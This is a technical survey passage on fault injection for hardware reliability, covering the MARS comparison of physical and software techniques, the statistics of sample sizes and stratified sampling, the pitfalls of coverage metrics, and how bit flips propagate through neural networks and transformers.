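The MARS experiments allowed a much stricter comparison because Arlat and colleagues applied three physical techniques and one software technique to the same type of node, with the same ball-rolling program as the workload and the same definitions of failure.

MARS nodes were supposed to be *fail-silent*, meaning that they would never send a wrong message that looked valid. This property saves hardware because the receiver can trust any valid message, so two nodes are enough, whereas the FTMP needed three processors for its vote. The scheme fails if a node sends a wrong message that looks valid, because the receiver will accept it. Arlat and colleagues counted such messages as fail-silence violations, which are a form of silent data corruption.

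Each node had two processors, one for the application and one for communication, and three levels of error detection:

- The hardware level included the processor's own checks, such as those for an illegal instruction or a forbidden address, and separate circuits on the board. The board circuits checked the parity of memory and prevented the node from transmitting outside its allotted time.
- The system software level consisted of checks in the operating system and checks that the compiler had inserted, for example to detect a variable outside its permitted range.
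- The end-to-end level consisted of checksums on messages and double execution, in which the node ran each task twice and compared the results.

The experimenters ran tests with both end-to-end checks switched off, with only checksums on, and with both on. The testbed had five nodes: the node under test, its undisturbed twin, one that compared their messages, one that supplied the simulated camera data, and one that loaded the programs.

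The team in Göteborg injected faults with heavy ions. They placed a processor in a miniature vacuum chamber with a small amount of californium-252, a radioactive metal that emits the ions. The ions flip bits inside the chip at random places and times, mostly one bit at a time in this type of processor. The chamber plugged into the processor's normal socket, and a shutter blocked the radiation while the node started up.

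When the team irradiated the application processor without either end-to-end check, 2.4% of the errors led to fail-silence violations. Adding checksums lowered the share, and adding double execution lowered it further, to 0.5%. The remaining 0.5% was surprising because a temporary fault should affect only one of the two executions, so comparing their results should reveal it. The team suspected *latch-up*, in which a particle opens an unintended current path in the chip that persists until the power is turned off. A mild latch-up could corrupt both executions in the same way.

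To test this, Arlat and colleagues added a third execution with fixed input and a known correct answer. The violations disappeared, and the third execution caught 0.8% of the errors. As they acknowledged, this fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the additional task also changed the software the processor was running.

Researchers in Toulouse tested pin forcing with MESSALINE, which forced up to three pins at a time on seven chips, most of them buffers connected directly to the processors. Only three of the 3,266 error reports they collected were fail-silence violations. Hardware checks caught more than 90% of the errors on the application side. Pin forcing exercised the checks outside the processor chip better than the other techniques did.

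The Vienna team used a commercial generator to send bursts of electromagnetic interference through two metal plates around the node's circuit board, or through a probe on top of a chip. Wires attached to some chips served as antennas. With the probe on the processor and no antennas, nearly all the errors were cases where the processor received an interrupt signal but could find no device that had sent it.

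The results of the burst experiments were hard to reproduce because slight changes in voltage altered them significantly. In one campaign with the plates, the system software caught most of the errors, whereas in other campaigns the hardware did. Arlat and colleagues distrusted that campaign and left it out of their comparison. A coverage figure from such bursts is therefore of little use outside the set-up that produced it.

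For the software technique, experimenters flipped one randomly chosen bit in the ball-rolling program's code or data before loading it. Up to 42% of the flips in data had no observable effect. The physical experiments have no comparable figure, because the experimenters kept injecting faults until the node failed. A software run might never have led to a failure, so a timer ended it. Arlat and colleagues left the software runs with no effect out of the comparison, so its percentages describe what happened to errors that became visible, not to all injected faults.

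### Where the techniques agreed and differed

Without either end-to-end check, the hardware detected more than 70% of the errors under every technique. When the end-to-end checks were on, the results differed greatly between techniques.

| Technique | Can the experimenter repeat a fault? | Share of errors that end-to-end checks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ions | No, but the overall percentages are reproducible | Under 3.6% |
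| Pin forcing | Yes, though the resulting error may differ | Under 0.2% |
| Electromagnetic bursts | No, and the percentages vary too | Under 0.5% |
| Software flips in code | Yes | 12% with checksums, 24.3% with both checks |
| Software flips in data | Yes | Over 95% |

Bit flips in data imitated the physical faults poorly. They mostly produced wrong numbers, which went undetected until a checksum or comparison caught them. Bit flips in code came closer, as they tended to send the program down a wrong path, and the hardware caught over 60% of the resulting errors even with the end-to-end checks on.

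With double execution off, code flips also caused a higher share of fail-silence violations than any of the physical techniques, both with no end-to-end check and with checksums alone. One plausible reason is that a flip made before loading stays in the program, unlike a brief disturbance on a pin, so the altered instruction can produce a wrong but believable value every time it runs.

With double execution on, the order changed, because heavy ions still caused violations but code flips no longer did. The two executions used separate copies of the code, so a single flip could corrupt only one of them, and comparing the results revealed the error. On a computer that runs the same copy twice, both results could be wrong in the same way. The good result for double execution therefore depends on MARS's use of separate copies as well as on the type of fault.

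Even code flips never triggered the separate error-detection circuits on the board in these experiments. The way parity checking works may explain why. A parity bit records whether a memory word contains an odd or even number of ones, and the hardware calculates it whenever a program writes the word. If software writes an already corrupted word, the hardware stores a parity bit that matches it, and the check passes. A particle that flips the same bit in the memory chip leaves the old parity bit in place, so the check detects the error.

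The software experiments do not show that the hardware checks are useless. Additional experiments with heavy ions and pin forcing produced almost no fail-silence violations when the board's circuits were switched off and both end-to-end checks were on. Arlat and colleagues still declined to call the hardware checks unnecessary, because they had not run the experiments with all of those checks disabled. They also had not measured detection times, and they expected hardware checks to react much faster than software ones.

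### Does it matter that the errors match?

Arlat and colleagues recommend comparing errors instead of faults, which requires a criterion for when two sets of errors are the same. The experiments on MARS measured errors through the system's detection mechanisms, so two different wrong states counted as the same if they triggered the same mechanism.

By a coarse measure, the code flips matched the physical faults, since the system software caught 4.6% to 6.5% of their errors, within the range for the physical techniques. But the compiler's checks made most of these detections, whereas the operating system's checks made most of those for physical faults. Hsueh and colleagues report a similar result for FIST, a Swedish tool that used both heavy ions and power supply disturbances. Both methods had similar effects on the program's control flow and data, but the ions mostly caused errors on the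 address lines, while the power disturbances mostly affected control signals.

How closely software-injected errors must match those caused by hardware faults therefore depends on the mechanism under test. Software bit flips are adequate for testing whether double execution catches a wrong result, but they are a poor way to rate a parity checker that they never trigger. Hsueh and colleagues similarly recommend hardware methods for low-level detection mechanisms and software methods for higher-level ones.

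Parity checking also shows how two techniques can give the same result and still mislead. If both flip one bit at a time in stored words and leave the parity bits unchanged, both will show that a parity check catches every error. But if a particle in the field flips two bits of the same word, the number of ones stays odd or even as before, and the check misses the error.

The californium source has this kind of limitation. Arlat and colleagues note that its particles do not perfectly imitate ions in space or the neutrons that cause most radiation-induced bit flips at ground level, for example in the ratio of multiple to single flips. They considered the source a practical substitute because exposing a computer to neutrons requires a room with concrete shielding. They cited research showing that neutrons mainly flip single bits in the chips of the time, but wanted more work on how well the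 source represents the effects of neutrons in other circuit technologies.

*Comparison and Integration of Three Diverse Physical Fault Injection Techniques*, an earlier report on the MARS project by Leber, Reisinger and colleagues, traces poor coverage to mistakes in designing a mechanism or to designing it for faults other than those that occur most often in operation. Injection can reveal only the mistakes. Someone has to examine machines in the field to find out whether the designers prepared for the right faults.

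## How many injections are enough, and what does the resulting percentage mean?

With any technique, experimenters can try only a tiny part of the *fault space*, the set of all possible injections across every location, bit and moment of the run. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) calculated that trying every single-bit flip in one megabyte of memory during a run of a billion clock cycles would take 266 million years of processor time.

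That figure assumes only one flip per run. At the error rates measured in large computer installations, the chance of one flip during such a run is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, and the chance of two independent flips is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, which is small enough to ignore. The argument does not cover a single particle that flips two neighbouring bits at once.

### Skipping runs whose result is known

Many points in the fault space don't need their own injection. If a program writes a value to memory in cycle 4 and next reads it in cycle 11, a flip at any time in between has the same effect, so one injection can stand for all seven cycles. If the program overwrites the value before reading it, the flip has no effect and no injection is needed. This shortcut, called *def/use pruning*, reduced one small test program's fault space from well over 100 million points to 19,553 injections without losing information.

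The results then have to be weighted by the number of points each injection represents. In an example from Schirmeier and colleagues, a fault space of 108 points shrinks to eight injections, each standing for seven points. If four of the eight cause a failure, they represent 28 of the 108 points, so coverage is 74.1%, not the 50% an unweighted count would give. For the real test program, coverage was 53.8% without weights and 87.1% with them. Without weights, a value that stays in memory for seven million cycles counts the same as one that stays for seven, although the first is far more exposed to radiation.

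Sampling from the pruned list causes a similar bias. To avoid it, the experimenter should draw points from the full fault space, run one injection for each group of equivalent drawn points, and count every drawn point in the result.

### The sample-size formula

Most fault spaces are still too large after pruning, so experimenters inject a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, complained that published experiments never quantified the confidence in their results, and showed how to calculate the number of faults needed for a chosen precision:

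n = N ÷ [1 + e²(N − 1) ÷ (t² p(1 − p))]

- *n* is the number of faults to inject.
- *N* is the number of possible faults, also called the population.
- *e* is the margin of error, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way.
- *t* depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%.
- *p* is the share of faults that the experimenter expects to cause a failure. If it is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice, because it gives the largest sample.

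The formula follows from how much random samples vary. If a share *p* of all faults cause failures, the share in a sample of *n* varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting *t* times this deviation equal to *e* gives n = t²p(1 − p)/e². The rest of the formula corrects for a finite population and hardly matters when *N* is large.

If a fault is a flip of any one bit in a neural network's weights, a network with 25 million 32-bit weights has *N* = 800 million possible faults. With *e* = 0.01, *t* = 2.576 and *p* = 0.5, about 16,600 injections are needed. A network ten times as large would need practically the same number, but reducing the margin of error *e* to 0.1 percentage points would raise it to about 1.66 million.

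### What the sample can and cannot show

These 16,600 injections give an estimate of the average over all 800 million bits. If 1% of the injections cause failures, the experimenter can be confident that the true average is within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%. The margin is this small because *p* turned out far below the cautious value of 0.5. The confidence limits for Delta-4's coverage also describe an average.

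A small group of dangerous bits barely affects the average, so the estimate can be correct without showing that the group exists. Suppose 8,000 of the 800 million bits would each make a detector miss every pedestrian. They are one in 100,000, so the sample has about an 85% chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one, that run is a single failure among thousands of results.

A campaign with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure probability. If each injection causes a failure with probability *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent injections is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 16,600 injections without a failure, the limit is about one in 5,500. A single failure would raise it to about 4.7/n.

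As the target rate shrinks, the number of injections needed soon becomes impractical. To support a claim that fewer than one fault in a million causes a failure, the experimenter needs three million injections without a failure. Palumbo and Finelli's requirement of fewer than one mishandled fault in ten million would take 30 million.

### When real faults are not uniform

Random sampling usually gives every point in the fault space the same chance of selection. This is right only if real faults are spread evenly too. Suppose 90% of a computer's bits are in main memory, where coverage is 99.9%, and 10% are in registers, where it is 90%. A uniform sample gives an overall coverage of about 98.9%. If half of all real faults occur in the registers, the true coverage is about 95%, and the share of unhandled faults is almost five times the sample's estimate.

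Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend drawing both the faults and the system's activity from the distributions expected in operation. An alternative is *stratified sampling*, in which the experimenter divides the fault space into classes, estimates coverage separately in each, and combines the results:

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

Here *C₁* is the coverage in the first class and *w₁* is the share of real faults that fall into it. If registers later turn out to fail more often in the field than expected, the analyst can change the weights without repeating any runs. The injections cannot supply these weights or the fault rate λ.

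Stratification can also save runs. The most efficient plan gives each class a number of injections proportional to its weight times √(C(1 − C)), where *C* is the coverage in that class. When each class in the example has half of all faults, registers should receive more than nine times as many injections as memory, because results in memory hardly vary. The experimenter does not know these coverages beforehand, so the plan must start from a guess or a small trial campaign.

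In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) built on earlier work that compared simple and stratified sampling over combinations of faults and system activity. That earlier work calculated confidence limits using a normal approximation, which assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve. The approximation is least reliable when failures are rare, as they should be in a good fault-tolerant system. In *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) examined whether the approximation was valid and considered Bayesian estimates, which combine the observed results with a prior assumption about coverage.

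### How coverage can rise while failures increase

Even with perfect sampling, coverage can be misleading for comparing two versions of a program. Suppose a program has 100 points in its fault space, and flips at 50 of them cause failures. Its coverage is 50%. Adding 100 points where a flip has no effect, for example by making the program wait before it starts, raises coverage to 75%, although flips at the same 50 points still cause failures.

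Schirmeier and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny program that prints "Hi". By adding four instructions that do nothing, they raised its coverage from 62.5% to 75%. Counting only active faults, as in the Delta-4 figures, would not prevent this. The added instructions could read the memory cells and discard the values, so that the program uses the corrupted data without any effect on its output.

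They also found the problem in real software. In earlier work, they had protected two test programs of the eCos operating system with checksums and duplicate copies of important data. The table shows the weighted results.

| Program | Coverage | Points where a flip causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2, original | 87.97% | 508 billion |
| BIN_SEM2, protected | 99.99% | 0.315 billion |
| SYNC2, original | 87.07% | 0.0855 billion |
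| SYNC2, protected | 98.76% | 0.502 billion |

Coverage improved in both programs, but only BIN_SEM2 became safer. In SYNC2, the number of harmful points grew almost sixfold. The protection made SYNC2 run 32 times as long and use nearly twice as much memory, so there were many more opportunities for a bit flip.

Schirmeier and colleagues propose comparing absolute numbers of failures. Let *w* be the size of the fault space, *F* the number of points that cause a failure, and *g* the tiny probability of a flip at any one point. The chance of one flip during a run is about *gw*, and the chance that it causes a failure is *F/w*. The chance of a failure is the product, about *gF*, which depends on the number of harmful points but not on the size of the fault space. To estimate *F* from a sample, an experimenter multiplies the share of failed injections by *w*. If 20 of 1,000 injections fail in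 a fault space of ten billion points, *F* is about 200 million.

This measure gives the risk per completed run, which is not always the quantity of interest. Per hour of running, the protected SYNC2 would fail about a fifth as often as the original. It is worse per completed run because each job takes so much longer. Coverage also remains usable in the product λ(1 − C), provided that λ is the rate at which faults strike that version of the program. Comparing values of *C* alone is a mistake, and Schirmeier and colleagues list several studies that made it, including a software-injection study of MARS.

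The analysis assumes single bit flips, evenly distributed over main memory, and a simple processor, but the basic point also applies to neural networks. If 1% of the bits are critical in each of two networks, the one with twice as many weights has twice as many critical bits.

### Sampling by layer and by bit

A designer who wants to protect a neural network needs to know which layers and bits are most vulnerable, which a single average for the whole network does not show. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested how finely an experimenter must divide the fault space to identify them. They used two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, and 10,000 test images.

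For comparison, the researchers first injected every possible fault. They held each bit of each weight at 0 and then at 1, and ran all the test images each time. ResNet-20 required 17.2 million faults and took about 37 days, while MobileNetV2 required 141 million and took about 54 days. They then tried four sampling plans, each designed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

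| Formula applied to | ResNet-20 injections | Average margin per layer | MobileNetV2 injections | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57% | 16,639 | 3.28% |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19% | 838,988 | 0.01% |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06% | 14,894,400 | 0.001% |
| Each bit position, with *p* estimated | 207,837 | 0.08% | 778,951 | 0.008% |

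The first plan missed the target because it put too few injections in individual layers. ResNet-20's first layer received only 27. The plan can still estimate the average for the whole network, which is what it was designed to do. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that it is not statistically valid, but this is true only of its figures for individual layers.

The last plan needed the fewest injections of those that met the target, 1.21% of all possible injections for ResNet-20 and 0.55% for MobileNetV2. Ruospo and colleagues calculated how much a flip in each bit position changes the weights on average, and assumed that larger changes are more likely to cause wrong answers. They gave the bits with the largest changes a *p* of 0.5 and the others a smaller value, which reduced the sample size.

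This is less cautious than always using 0.5. If a bit is more dangerous than its estimated *p* suggests, it receives too few injections, and at *p* = 0 the formula gives none. The exhaustive campaigns showed that the assumption worked for these two networks, but it cannot be confirmed this way for networks too large to test exhaustively.

### Grouping faults by the corrupted value

The effect of a bit flip depends on both the bit's position and the number it corrupts. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the sample further. For each layer and bit position, it groups the stored numbers into intervals within which a flip causes a similar change. It finds these intervals with a *regression tree*, a method that repeatedly splits a range where the quantity of interest changes most.

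TreeFI then gives each interval a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change. It makes the most injections in intervals that are common and have a score near 0.5, because their results are hardest to predict. This is the efficient stratified plan described above, with the risk score in place of the unknown failure rate. At the end, TreeFI weights each interval's measured failure rate by how often its values occur.

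Bires and colleagues first tested flips in activations, the numbers that pass between layers. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. Ruospo and colleagues' last plan needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and an exhaustive campaign took 9.4 million injections. TreeFI's estimates were also closer to the exhaustive results. The largest saving was 72-fold, on DeiT-Small, a larger image classifier. The savings were smaller for weights, between 6.4-fold and 17.9-fold, because weights vary less than activations.

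Much of the gain in accuracy came from the final weighting. When Bires and colleagues applied the same weights to the older method's results on another network, DeiT-Tiny, the estimates matched TreeFI's.

Whether TreeFI meets the one-point target depends on its settings. Of 88 combinations tried on ResNet8, 28 missed the target for at least one layer and bit position. The failures came from settings in which the risk score jumps too abruptly from low to high, while moderate settings all met the target. Bires and colleagues had no exhaustive results for the larger networks, so they could only compare TreeFI with other sampling methods there. They also tested only single bit flips in 32-bit numbers, although they expect the approach to work for other formats.

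A margin of one percentage point is also lenient for most bits. If flipping a bit changes the answer in 0.01% of cases, an estimate of zero is well within the margin. TreeFI is therefore good at finding the most vulnerable layers and bits, but a campaign with this margin cannot show that a bit meets a strict safety target.

### Searching for critical bits

*BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) searches for the bits whose corruption is dangerous. It assumes that a network's computations are approximately *monotonic*, meaning that a larger error in a value has at least as large an effect on the output. If so, when flipping one bit causes a failure, flipping a more significant bit that pushes the value in the same direction should cause one too. Each value would then have a boundary between harmless and critical bits.

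The experimenter can then find the boundary by repeatedly halving the range. With 32 candidate bits, this takes about five injections instead of 32. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it labelled critical were critical. Chen and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed random injection with much less computation. Still, it missed about one critical bit in 230, and it could miss more in a network where a moderate error does harm but a larger one does not.

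A guided search has the greatest advantage over random injection when dangerous faults are rare. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that no random single injection into a simulated driving system led to a safety hazard, while a search guided by a probabilistic model of the system found 561 critical faults. An exhaustive search of just 41 fault types would have taken 272 days. Because the 561 faults were chosen deliberately, engineers can use them to see where the system is vulnerable but not to estimate its failure rate.

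## What happens when hardware faults strike a neural network?

Neural networks long had a reputation for degrading gracefully. A conventional program can go badly wrong when one number changes, but a network adds up thousands of small contributions, so a single wrong weight ought to make little difference.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) studied how errors spread through networks on accelerators, chips built for a network's arithmetic. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), reviewing such work in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, highlight the study's finding that the damage depended strongly on which bit flipped, with the high exponent bits of floating-point weights causing disproportionately large deviations. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018)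 related fault rates to accuracy on a large scale and found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude with the model, the type of layer and the structure of the network.

Neural networks have a long-standing reputation for tolerating faults, and it holds for many single faults. In *MRFI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11, an image classifier, and averaged the effect over 10,000 images. By the last layers, nearly every value differed from the reference run. Yet accuracy stayed at 76.49% when the flip was in an activation, and fell only to 76.34% when it was in a weight. Most of the differences were too small to change the network's answer, so the number of affected values is a poor measure of the damage.

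Other campaigns found far more harm. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, report that flipping one exponent bit per image in the weights of VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-11, corrupted the result in 11.8% of cases.

### One flip in one number

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

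(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction),

where the fraction lies between 0 and 1. The number 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. The table shows what different flips do to it.

| Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit, worth 128 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Next exponent bit, worth 64 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.5 |
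| Lowest exponent bit, worth 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

For most weights, only one of the 32 possible bit flips produces an enormous number. Most weights are smaller than 2 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes the number much larger. If the weight's size is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip changes the stored exponent from 127 to 255, a code reserved for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. If the size is 2 or more, the same flip shrinks the number almost to zero.

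This could explain the 11.8% for VGG-16. If the top exponent bit caused nearly all the harm, flips spread evenly over the eight exponent bits would be harmful in at most one case in eight, or 12.5%. If the other 24 bits were harmless, flips spread over all 32 would be harmful in about 3% of cases. A corruption rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter states which bits could be flipped.

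Many deployed networks are converted to use 8-bit integers instead, which is called *quantisation*. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the software stores each as a whole number of steps of 1/127. The weight 0.5 becomes 64, or 01000000. Flipping its lowest bit gives 65, a change of less than 0.01. Flipping the sign bit gives −64, a weight of about −0.5. That change of 128 steps, or about 1, is the largest a single flip can cause.

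A fixed-point format limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, but the limit only helps if the format's range suits the layer. Huang and colleagues compared several formats for VGG-16, including a 16-bit fixed-point format whose highest value bit is worth 2 in every layer. In a layer with weights around 0.05, flipping that bit changes a weight by 40 times its size. If the range is fitted to a layer with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the same bit is worth only 0.05. In their experiments, VGG-16 tolerated errors best with formats fitted to each layer, and less well with floating-point formats.

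Some numbers in a quantised network also have more than eight bits. The conversion used in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) keeps the biases, which are constants added to each sum, as 32-bit numbers. The running sums inside an accelerator are wide too. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) models an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds the products in a 24-bit register. A flip in the highest bit below that register's sign bit changes the sum by about 4.2 million, 256 times the largest possible product of two signed 8-bit integers.

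### From a huge number to a wrong answer

A bit flip can change a weight in a *convolutional* layer from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a sum at each position. These sums form a *feature map*. The corrupted weight is used in every sum of its feature map, whereas a corrupted activation affects only the sums near its position. This helps explain why weight flips in the first layer of VGG-11 caused larger errors than activation flips.

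The network first multiplies the corrupted weight by an activation. If the activation at some position is 0, the product is 0 and the corrupted weight has no effect there. This happens often because many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If the activation is 0.8, the product is about 1.4 × 10³⁸, which makes every other term in the sum negligible.

ReLU turns a huge negative sum into 0, so the network loses part of a feature map but can still use the others. However, ReLU passes a huge positive sum through unchanged. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite earlier work that also found positive weights more dangerous than negative ones.

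Many networks next apply *max-pooling*, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small square. It therefore keeps a huge number produced by a fault and discards the correct numbers beside it. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues note in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) that an error just before this step can remove important features from the image.

*Batch normalisation*, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range during ordinary operation, can make matters worse. For each sum *s*, it computes

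γ(s − μ)/√v + β,

where μ and *v* are the mean and variance from the training data, and γ and β are constants learned in training. If √v is well below 1, the division makes a huge number still larger. Once the result exceeds about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest value a 32-bit number can hold, it becomes infinity. Multiplying infinity by 0, or subtracting infinity from infinity, gives NaN, and any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

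Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that the most sensitive parameter in their network was γ, whose values all lay between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit turned values above 1 into NaN, which spread until the whole output was wrong. The same flip made values below 1 so large that the calculation usually ended in infinity.

Their network was a U-Net with 31 million parameters, trained on images of driving scenes to perform *segmentation*, which means assigning each pixel a class such as road, vegetation or sky. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips in the 12 highest bit positions and measured how many pixels changed class in ten test images.

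Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could predict the damage from a bit flip in the last layer without running an injection. The network gives each pixel a score for each of six classes and picks the class with the highest score. Flipping the top exponent bit of a class's bias makes the bias enormous but keeps its sign. If the bias is positive, the network then picks that class at every pixel, so when the class covers 45% of the pixels, the other 55% are wrong. If the bias is negative, the network never picks that class, so when the class covers 4% of the pixels, only that 4% is wrong. Averaging over the six biases gives a prediction that 37.3% of pixels will change. In the injections, 34% changed, and the researchers attribute the gap to the random flips not falling equally on the six biases.

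An object detector typically converts each box's raw score to a value between 0 and 1 and discards boxes that fall below a threshold. If a fault makes the raw score a huge negative number, the converted score becomes 0 and the detector discards the box, which can make it miss a pedestrian. A huge positive number becomes 1 and can create a confident detection where there is no object. NaN usually removes the box as well, because the comparison "NaN > 0.5" evaluates to false.

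Gräfe and colleagues report that one weight fault per image in RetinaNet, a detector trained on everyday photographs, produced incorrect detections in 4.2% of cases. Infinity or NaN appeared in fewer than 1% of cases, so a monitor that checks only for these values would miss most of the incorrect detections.

### How the tools inject faults

An injection tool can overwrite a weight before the network runs, but it has to change activations during the run, because they exist only then. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building networks, lets users attach a *hook* to a layer. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls after the layer computes its outputs, and it can change those outputs before the next layer uses them. The injection tool PyTorchFI uses hooks to corrupt activations and alters weights directly.

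TensorFI does a similar job for the TensorFlow framework. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues modified its successor, TensorFI2, to work on parameters in place, because extra copies of a large network take up too much memory. Beyer and colleagues wrote two other tools for TensorFlow, InjectTF and InjectTF2. InjectTF builds a second version of the network in which a wrapper around each chosen operation can corrupt that operation's result. InjectTF2 runs the network once up to the chosen layer, stores the outputs, and reruns only the remaining layers for each injection. This saves a lot of time but can take up 100 gigabytes of storage.

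PyTorchALFI, which Gräfe and colleagues built on PyTorchFI, is designed for large campaigns. It draws all the faults in advance and stores them in a file that lists each fault's layer, position within the layer and bit. A second file records the value before and after each flip. The experimenter can apply the same faults to another version of the network and compare the results image by image. Each weight fault can last for one image, a batch or the whole test set.

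The tool can also pick layers at random with probability proportional to their size. Without this option, a layer with 1,000 weights would receive as many flips as one with a million, which would bias the average just as unweighted results do after def/use pruning.

All these tools work on the network as the framework represents it. A tool can instead inject faults into the instructions that a graphics processor (GPU) executes. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses NVBitFI, which intercepts instructions during the run and flips a bit in a register that one of them uses. This is slower than changing a layer's output, but it also reaches calculations missing from the framework's description of the network, such as computing a memory address.

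### Which parts of a network are most vulnerable?

Different ways of injecting faults produce different results. Beyer and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of each layer of a small network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The last layer was the most critical. This is expected when every layer receives exactly one wrong output, because the last layer has few outputs and no later layer can dilute the error.

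Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, flipped weights instead and found that the first layers were the most vulnerable. Both results can be true. An early filter has few weights, but each takes part in many sums, and every later layer depends on the result. Designers may therefore need to protect different layers against memory faults than against arithmetic faults.

The harm a fault does also depends on how the software implements an operation. In another traffic-sign network, faults in additions did more harm than faults in multiplications, although the network contained fewer additions. Beyer and colleagues had expected multiplication faults to do the most harm. The software built the activation function from several elementary operations, and the last was an addition, so all of the layer's outputs passed through it. Another implementation of the same function could be most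 vulnerable at a different operation.

In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) estimated each feature map's vulnerability by multiplying the probability that a hardware error originates in that map by the probability that the error then changes the network's answer. They used the map's share of all multiplications as the first probability and injected errors to estimate the second. On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs.

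Injections rarely change the network's answer, so such a campaign needs many of them. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much each injection changed the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss changes when the network's confidence falls, even if its answer stays the same. For ResNet-50, another image classifier, this method gave comparable estimates about ten times faster. The loss is useful for ranking feature maps, but it does not measure how often the network will give a wrong answer.

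### When faults accumulate

A bit flip in an activation normally disappears when the next image arrives, but one in a stored weight stays until the software reloads the weight, so faults can accumulate. Guimarães and colleagues tested this on a small processor board with three tiny networks that classify aerial photographs. The networks had between 840 and 3,744 weights, each stored as a 4-bit or 8-bit integer.

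The researchers flipped one random bit in a layer and ran all the test images through the network. If every answer matched the reference run, they left the flip in place and added another. Once an answer changed, they recorded the combination of flips, reloaded the correct weights and started again. They continued until each layer had produced 100 wrong answers.

Guimarães and colleagues found that the low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, which are wrong answers without an alarm. They report that corrupting the high bits tended to crash the program instead, so their result doesn't show which bits cause the most failures overall. It therefore need not contradict the rule that higher bits do more harm, which Huang and colleagues had observed in a 16-bit fixed-point network, where tolerance improved steadily from the highest bit to the lowest.

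Guimarães and colleagues also compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights. The "packed" layout puts two weights in each byte, while the "unpacked" layout gives each weight its own byte and leaves half the bits unused. Packed networks failed after fewer bit flips, and the researchers conclude that packing severely degrades reliability.

This conclusion has the same problem that Schirmeier and colleagues found with coverage. The unpacked layout occupies twice as much memory, so radiation would cause about twice as many flips per hour. If half of those fall on unused bits and have no effect, the same number hit weights in both layouts. Unpacked storage is safer over time only if it tolerates more than twice as many flips.

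The same caution applies to *pruning*, which removes the less important parts of a network. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned their U-Net from 31 million parameters to 0.31 million and found that it tolerated individual flips less well. But the pruned network has only a hundredth as many bits that can flip, so it will have fewer harmful flips per hour unless each flip is about 100 times as likely to cause harm. They acknowledge that network size affects how often faults occur, but their error rates measure only what happens after a flip.

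Deliberate attacks differ from accidental faults because an attacker looks for the worst possible combination of bits to flip. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

### Transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Large language models use another design, the *transformer*, which represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers and lets these lists influence one another. Some robots use a large language model to plan their actions.

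Xie and colleagues tested a system of this kind in the video game Minecraft. A language model, the planner, splits a task such as "obtain an iron sword" into steps, and a smaller network, the controller, carries out each step. The faults came from a model of a chip running at reduced voltage, which saves energy but makes some calculations finish too late and give wrong bits. Both networks worked well when up to about one bit in ten million was wrong. At higher error rates, up to one in a thousand, the controller was much more robust than the planner.

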